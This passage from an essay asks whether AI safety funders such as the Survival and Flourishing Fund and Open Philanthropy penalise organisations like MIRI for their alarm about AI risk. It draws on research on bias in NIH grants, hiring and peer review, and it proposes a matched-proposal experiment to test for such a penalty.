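| AI Futures Project | 2025 | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | 313 | 11 | 21 | 37 | 383 |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

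In 2025, 97% of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track's three recommenders and none came from the simulated average recommender, which was the source of nearly three-quarters of FAR.AI's money. This suggests that a few people were very keen on MIRI and most were not, while a wider group thought moderately well of FAR.AI. A funder that required broad agreement might have treated the two very differently, even if nobody on its panel penalised grantees for being alarmed about AI risk.

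The Fairness Track recommended funding for FAR.AI in both years but none for any of the three alarmed organisations in either. A difference in priorities explains the lack of funding at least as well as dislike of alarm does. The track existed to bring in people concerned with fairness, and much of its money went to university groups working on responsible AI. In 2024 it also recommended nothing for the Alignment Research Center, which is much less alarmed, or for the MATS training programme.

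The totals for the alarmed groups didn't move together either. Between the two rounds, MIRI's total rose about thirtyfold and the AI Futures Project's rose fourfold, while the Center for AI Safety's fell by three-quarters. The Fund's total recommendation budget rose from $19 million to $34 million. All three organisations remained alarmed, so something other than their alarm must have driven at least some of these changes.

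The AI Futures Project's Main Track figure rose from $71,000 to $1.53 million, most likely because it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, between the two rounds. Its Freedom Track figure hardly changed. The cause of the Main Track increase is less certain because none of that track's publicly named recommenders served in both years, and the 2025 panel included Soares and Bourgon of MIRI, who are more alarmed about AI risk than almost anyone.

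Their presence also makes MIRI's figures harder to interpret. The earlier rules barred recommenders from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, at most four of the six Main Track recommenders could have given MIRI anything in 2025. MIRI also needed money more in 2025 than in 2024. Of its 2025 total, $1,392,000 was a promise to match other people's donations, and the process evaluated applicants more highly for this form of funding.

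A zero in the table doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion, either. The more money an applicant gets from one recommender, the less good the next dollar does, so a second recommender who likes the applicant may sensibly spend elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later used the curves to work out who would have benefited from a bigger budget. According to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), an extra $15 million would have brought MIRI $160,000 and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, $1,210,000. So after the main round, the recommenders saw much more use for additional money at METR than at MIRI, though a recommender could make that judgment while admiring both.

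### How individual scores could reveal a penalty

The individual curves would be much more informative than the track totals if the Fund also recorded each recommender's estimate of the risk. Here are invented scores for the first dollar given to two applicants with similar work.

| | Alarmed applicant | Other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender who puts the risk at 10% | 4 | 6 |
| Recommender who puts the risk at 60% | 7 | 7 |

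The less worried recommender scores the alarmed applicant two points lower than its rival, while the more worried one scores them equally. Generosity alone would not explain this difference, because a more generous second recommender would raise both scores in the bottom row. If the alarmed applicant were simply weaker, both recommenders should mark it down.

Because the two applicants do similar work, a disagreement about which agendas are relevant can't easily explain those two points. The two points might also come from the other recommender overrating a like-minded applicant. And if every recommender penalised alarm equally, the comparison wouldn't reveal the penalty, because the applicant would just seem weak.

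With many applicants and recommenders, an analyst could estimate this effect and see whether it was larger than the noise in people's scores. But one round has only twelve recommenders, and not all of them examine every application closely, so the Fund would need to pool several rounds. It would also need to ask recommenders for their estimates before they read anything, so that the discussions didn't change the answers.

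### Lessons from American medical research

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, has worked for years on a problem with the same structure. Unlike the AI safety funders, it has let researchers study rejected applications as well as successful ones.

*Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011) studied 83,188 applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 2000 to 2006. Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win one. After the researchers adjusted for education, training, previous awards, publications and employer, a gap of 10 points remained. The adjustment removed less of the gap than many people had expected, but the remaining gap isn't proof of bias by reviewers, because it includes the effect of everything the researchers couldn't measure.

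In a 2018 follow-up, Ginther and other colleagues measured publication records better, using 2,397 of the short biographies in which applicants list their papers. Black applicants listed fewer papers, with fewer citations, and these differences explained a substantial part of the funding gap. Anyone comparing AI safety groups by a crude measure, such as the number of publications, should likewise expect to miss differences that explain part of a funding gap.

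In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) used the text of applications from 2011 to 2015 to sort them into about 150 topics. Black scientists more often proposed research on communities and populations, which won grants less often than research on biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for more than 20% of the funding gap, even after the researchers adjusted for applicants' past achievements. Differences also arose when reviewers decided which applications to discuss and when they scored them.

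Topic here corresponds to research agenda in AI safety. A later reanalysis by Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) found that reviewers' low opinion of certain subjects explained little of the result. The agency consists of separate institutes, some of which fund a much smaller share of the applications they receive. Half of the Black scientists' applications fell within a tenth of the topics. Reviewers scored those topics about as well as others, but the applications went mainly to institutes with low award rates.

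An AI safety funder could produce the same pattern by accident. If applications for theoretical work go to a programme with two overworked staff, and applications for policy work go to a larger team with more money, theorists will do badly even if everyone who reads their proposals likes them. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know which programme handled each application, and funders rarely publish that.

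The most direct evidence came from an experiment in which Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers score 1,200 past applications, a third of them from Black scientists, both in full and with the applicants' identities removed. White scientists' applications scored better in full, and removing identities cut the difference roughly in half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations in the matched applications. The white scientists' scores fell while the Black scientists' scores stayed the same, so the reviewers seem to have been raising white scientists' scores for identity or reputation, not lowering Black scientists' scores. An AI safety funder might likewise treat organisations that are alarmed about AI risk neutrally but favour familiar, calm ones, and the alarmed organisations would lose as much money as if the funder had marked them down.

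The small number of applicants is a serious obstacle to replicating these studies. To detect a gap between success rates of 30% and 20%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real gap, an analyst needs about 290 applicants in each group. Coefficient Giving made roughly 230 public AI safety grants in 2025. Even with rejected applications included, few applications would state a clear estimate of the risk, and many would come from the same organisations.

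An experiment like the one on identities would need fewer applicants, because each application would be compared with another version of itself. It would try the earlier test on real reviewers, using two proposals that differ only in whether they include a risk estimate. It would still work badly for a group like MIRI, whose main product is now its argument about the risk.

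## How far can a funder's stated reasons be trusted?

Because there are so few comparable grantees, much of the case for or against a penalty depends on the reasons funders give. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it found MIRI's research unimpressive and its agenda unlikely to help much, and that it counted MIRI's pessimism in MIRI's favour. Anyone who believes all of this has little reason to suspect a direct penalty that year, though critics can doubt it without accusing anyone of lying.

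A stated rationale can be incomplete. In 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that a committee's aggregated judgments had set the size of MIRI's grant. That was presumably true, but readers couldn't tell what any member thought. People tend to fill such gaps with what they already suspect, which may be why Muehlhauser found most guesses about refusals wrong.

A rationale can also be diplomatic. A funder who thinks a group's research is poor may say it has other priorities, to protect the group's feelings and its chances with other donors. The 2016 write-up was not diplomatic in this sense, since it compared the grantee to an unsupervised graduate student. Still, a funder that disliked a group's alarm about AI risk, and was embarrassed to say so, might criticize the group's mathematics instead.

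The influence of a grantmaker's views on risk is hardest to detect when the grantmaker sincerely believes the stated reason. A grantmaker who finds an applicant's belief in near-certain doom far-fetched might read the applicant's proofs more suspiciously, find more wrong with them, and honestly report a low opinion of the research. Leaked emails could expose an incomplete or diplomatic explanation, but they wouldn't reveal this influence, because the grantmaker would have told colleagues the same thing.

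### Choosing first and explaining later

Psychologists have studied how people justify choices made partly for other reasons. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of decisions about jobs and college admissions in which the candidates differed by gender or race. Participants exaggerated the importance of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had, whether they favoured their own group or another. Norton and colleagues argue that such reasoning lets people discriminate while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

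In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied how gender bias enters hiring decisions. Participants evaluated either a man or a woman for police chief, and the applicant was either streetwise or formally educated. They changed their view of what the job required to match the man's strengths, but did not see him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

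A grantmaker choosing between two AI safety groups, one with bold ideas and few papers and the other with many papers and modest ideas, could justify either choice. "We value originality" and "we value a publication record" would both sound reasonable as the reason for a single decision. A reader would notice a problem only by comparing many decisions and finding that the funder's standards always favored the group less alarmed about AI risk.

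The evidence for this effect has become weaker since 2005. A larger replication in 2020 combined materials from two of the original hiring papers, and its male evaluators slightly favoured the female candidate, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Female evaluators had no consistent preference, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria people endorsed. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 thought the men would discriminate against women. But participants who considered themselves especially objective did adjust their criteria, this time in the woman's favour. So people may still fit their reasons to their preferences, even though the preference in the original experiments did not reappear.

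Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025) found discrimination against women in a hiring experiment designed to rule out both dislike of women and accurate beliefs about average ability as causes (*Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*). Some of the choices revealed more clearly than others that gender had played a part, and anyone who reads a funder's explanations faces the same difficulty in telling what influenced a decision.

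### Judging the methods by the results

Experiments on journal referees are more relevant to the suspicion about MIRI, because they concern professional judgments of research. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology to review a short manuscript, and received 67 reviews. He assumed that the reviewers shared the journal's outlook. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, an effect that behaviourists generally denied.

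Every referee read the same introduction and methods. Mahoney varied the results by swapping the labels on the curves, so the same data supported the behaviourist view in one version and contradicted it in another. Some referees saw no results, and others saw ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured or opposed the behaviourist view. The ratings below run from 0 to 6.

| Results the referee saw | Methods rating | Publication recommendation | Referees who noticed an error |
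|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed, presented as support | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, presented as contradiction | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Mahoney had accidentally written that the experimenters divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who liked the results pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who disliked them.

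The referees who complained about the error were right. A funder's criticisms can also all be correct and still reflect bias, if the funder would have missed the same faults in work it agreed with. The outside reviewers in 2016 found real gaps in one of MIRI's proofs, and Soares accepted that the proof was lax. A critic could still ask whether the reviewers would have looked as hard at a paper from an institute less alarmed about AI.

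Mahoney's groups were small, and the difference in methods ratings only just reached statistical significance. His referees predicted that their ratings of the methods would correlate at 0.69, but the actual correlation was 0.03. When referees disagree this much, one harsh review is weak evidence about either the research or the reviewer's prejudices.

Koehler (1993) found the same tendency in a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced science students and a survey of working scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the conclusions agreed with what they already believed. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. In another experiment, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about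 it (*Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*). Those who predicted correctly judged the study's methods more favourably.

If Koehler's pattern holds for grants, a reader should trust a funder's specific complaints more than its overall verdict. In MIRI's case, the remarks about running times and missing literature would deserve more weight than the advisers' final comparison of the whole agenda with other approaches.

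The likely mechanism is uneven scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996) investigated the idea that people accept at face value the arguments that suit their beliefs and examine the rest closely. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which medical reviewers behaved similarly. The 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedics journals, read a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, scored its methods lower, and were less likely to recommend it. Nobody had told them which result to hope for, so the trial is stronger evidence of a preference for positive findings than of loyalty to a theory.

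These effects may be smaller than the early studies suggest. The organisers of a later field experiment registered their plans in advance and sent reviewers dummy submissions. In its report on the experiment, Discover noted that earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects.

Reviewers can also give serious reasons for decisions that are close to arbitrary. In 1982 two psychologists described resubmitting 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Reviewers or editors recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws". This doesn't prove prejudice against unknown institutions, as readers often assume, because the journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, they would have turned down at least eight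 of the nine about 44% of the time. The study is better evidence that the serious reasons reviewers give for a rejection may not be the actual ones.

### Novel proposals

MIRI's agenda was unusual as well as based on alarm about AI risk, and evaluators may mark down unusual work regardless of its conclusions. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied this in a real competition for medical research grants (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, producing 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

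In Boudreau and colleagues' data, scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel proposals did badly. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. This effect accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the penalty for high novelty was about as large. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts give lower scores because they notice more of a proposal's faults. Christiano was an exception in 2016, since he had thought about MIRI's topics the longest of the advisers but was the most optimistic.

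The evaluators couldn't see applicants' names, so reputation can't explain the novelty penalty, and hiding names wouldn't remove it. The result gives some support to the view that MIRI's strange agenda lost it money and its risk estimate made no difference. But it doesn't establish that the evaluators were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read each proposal but not how novel it was, so they couldn't rule out that very novel projects really do have worse prospects.

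### When it is reasonable to discount a surprising result

A careful evaluator should sometimes think less of a study because of its conclusion. If a researcher reports that a familiar drug doubles people's height, a mistake is more likely than a discovery. Koehler concluded that the pattern in his experiments might be defensible for this reason. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) discusses the related question of whether a result that supports a researcher's favoured theory should carry the same weight as one that refutes it.

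The arithmetic is simple enough to follow with invented numbers. An evaluator thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and that 30% of studies on the subject have hidden flaws. A sound study reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If a study supports the claim, the chance that it is flawed becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.14) ≈ 60%,

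where 0.14 is the chance that a sound study would support so unlikely a claim. If the study had come out against the claim, the chance of a flaw would have been only 20%. An evaluator who gave the claim even odds would put it at 30% in both cases. Two honest people can therefore rate identical methods very differently, and a funder who doubts catastrophe can reasonably be warier of research that predicts it.

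The evaluator should still learn something from the surprising study. In the example, the claim's probability should rise from 5% to about 16%. It rises to only 9% if the evaluator uses the conclusion to infer a 60% chance of a flaw and then treats that figure as an independent discovery about the methods, because this counts the surprise twice. A grantmaker would make the same mistake by writing "the research is weak, and besides, its conclusions are implausible" when the implausibility was the main reason for thinking the research weak.

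It also makes less sense to discount a funder's stated reason when it cites a flaw that readers can see for themselves. For example, eight children can't be divided evenly into groups of three, whatever the motives of the person who points this out. An evaluator with little time may sensibly check surprising papers more closely, but can't then fairly compare the number of errors found in them with the number found in papers that got a quick read.

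It also doesn't justify a lower opinion of work whose conclusions have nothing to do with the risk. An author's expectation that humanity will die doesn't make their theorem about reasoning under logical uncertainty less likely to be correct, so marking the theorem down for that reason would be a direct penalty.

The most serious problem arises when the applicant's whole purpose is to change the funder's estimate of the risk. A funder that discounts every argument for a higher risk because it already believes the risk is low will change its mind slowly, if at all. Adding reviewers will not help much if the funder picks people who share that belief, because they will all err in the same direction.

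### How well do these findings apply to grants?

The hiring experiments transfer least well to grantmaking. Their participants made quick decisions about imaginary candidates and had nothing at stake, whereas Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and had to defend his views to colleagues. A person's gender also has no bearing on how to run a police force, while beliefs about AI risk can affect which research an organisation chooses and how useful that research is. The experiments make it believable that people fit reasons to choices, but not that grantmakers do so often or against alarmed applicants.

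Journal referees are more like grantmakers, since both judge technical work within a speciality. But referees check finished results, while grantmakers mostly judge plans, which probably leaves more room for prior beliefs. Judging a plan also makes some influence from those beliefs legitimate, because the plan's relevance depends on the risk. Grantmakers can talk to applicants for months and watch what they do with the money, which ought to correct some first impressions, although a long relationship may also make an impression harder to change.

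The medical competition is the closest match because it involved real proposals and real grants. But its evaluators judged short, anonymous submissions from single authors. Nobody could anonymise MIRI's work, because anyone qualified to evaluate it would recognise it.

### What makes a rationale more believable?

Length is a poor guide, since someone who has unconsciously chosen the reasons to suit the decision can write about them at length. These features are harder to produce afterwards:

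- The funder fixed its criteria before it saw the work. In an experiment on studies of child care, people who hadn't committed themselves to a standard of evidence rejected the methods of studies whose findings contradicted what they already believed. Those who had committed themselves in advance didn't.
- Outsiders can identify the reviewers, or the reviewers have no stake in the decision.
- Giving the reason cost the funder something, as when Moskovitz admitted that he would turn down work he expected to do good.
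- The grantee could reply in public.
- The funder applied the same standard to other applicants.

MIRI's smallest and largest grants from Open Philanthropy make a useful comparison.

| Feature | 2016 write-up | 2020 page |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in advance | Set questions for the advisers, but no set weights | None published |
| Reviewers | Eight outsiders, plus four named advisers who had helped write a rival agenda | A named committee, with no individual opinions |
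| Cost to the funder | Blunt criticism of its own grantee, and admitted doubts about its own judgment | Very little |
| Grantee's reply | MIRI and Soares both published responses | MIRI's staff reviewed the page beforehand |
| Same standard for others | Amount based on likely grants to good academics | Same committee and nearly the same wording as for Ought |

The 2016 reasons are much more credible, except on the last point, where neither set of reasons can be checked much. Open Philanthropy also later acted as those reasons implied it would, by increasing the grant after an outside expert praised logical induction. This suggests the reasons were real, since invented ones would have been a poor guide to its next decision.

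Even so, the 2016 write-up is much stronger evidence about quality than about relevance. The outside reviewers could set AI risk aside, but the advisers had to consider it to judge relevance, and no procedure on the list would have kept their view of it from affecting that judgment. The 2020 page fails most of the checks, which makes it uninformative but not suspicious, because Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI more money than ever and had little reason to hide a penalty behind a short explanation.

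### A test with matched proposals

Researchers could turn the earlier idea of comparing proposals that differ only in their risk estimate into an experiment. They could write a dozen realistic proposals from imaginary AI safety groups and prepare three versions of each. One version would include a sentence putting the chance of catastrophe at 95%, another would put it at 5%, and the third would give no figure. Each grantmaker would see only one version of any proposal. They would score its quality and relevance separately, recommend an amount, and write a short explanation. The researchers would need to ask for each grantmaker's own risk estimate well beforehand.

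A second experiment would hold the risk estimate constant and vary only disclosure. The group would promise to publish its results, show them to the funder in confidence, or keep them within the group. The confidential version would distinguish a funder who dislikes secrecy from one who just needs something to evaluate.

| Explanation | If only the stated risk changes | If only disclosure changes |
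|---|---|---|
| The funder penalises alarm | The 95% version gets less money | No difference |
| The funder judges research quality | No difference | Little difference if the funder can see the results |
| The funder judges relevance by its own view of the risk | No difference between versions, but worried grantmakers prefer different agendas | No difference |
| The funder dislikes secrecy | No difference | Both private versions get less money |
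| The funder can't evaluate hidden work | No difference | Only the version hidden from the funder gets less money |

If the alarmed version received a lower quality score as well as less money, the grantmakers' opinion of the research would be sincere but influenced by the applicant's alarm. If it received the same quality score but less money, they would be knowingly penalising alarm or worrying about how the grant would look. Their written explanations might also show the pattern Norton and colleagues described, with more complaints about a thin publication record in the alarmed version, although the record was identical in both.

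Another version, putting the chance of catastrophe at 1%, would show whether grantmakers disliked all confident claims or only alarming ones.

The test would not need many grantmakers. In the medical competition, individual scores varied by about 1.7 points after accounting for each proposal's quality and each evaluator's generosity. If AI safety grantmakers were about as inconsistent, a test in which 30 of them each scored 12 proposals, half in an alarmed version and half in a calm one, would have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of about half a point out of ten. With ten grantmakers, the test could reliably detect only a penalty of about 0.9 points or more. Adding more versions would require more people. Few funders employ even ten people who evaluate this work, so researchers would have to recruit from several funders, and the average result might not describe any one funder.

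A more serious difficulty is that evaluators may guess the study's purpose. In the 2020 hiring replication, participants who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour the woman, possibly to avoid looking sexist. AI safety grantmakers know about the argument over MIRI, and they would notice a sentence about a 95% chance of catastrophe. Researchers could disguise the purpose by also varying budgets, locations and staff, but some grantmakers would still work it out. Because those grantmakers might try to be fair, finding no penalty would be weak evidence that none existed, but finding one despite their efforts would be strong evidence that it did.

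A grantmaker could also mark down a group for seeming inconsistent if it thinks catastrophe is 95% likely but proposes a modest improvement to a benchmark. The researchers would therefore need to choose agendas that people with very different risk estimates could plausibly pursue. The scores would probably not reflect a donor's fear of embarrassment, because an imaginary grant can't attract bad press.

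Nobody appears to have published a test like this on AI safety grantmakers. A funder could run a simpler one on real applications by removing applicants' risk estimates from the copies given to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. The reviewers would be making real decisions and would have less reason to suspect an experiment. Some would guess the missing estimate from the agenda or the organisation's name, so any difference between the two halves would probably understate the penalty.
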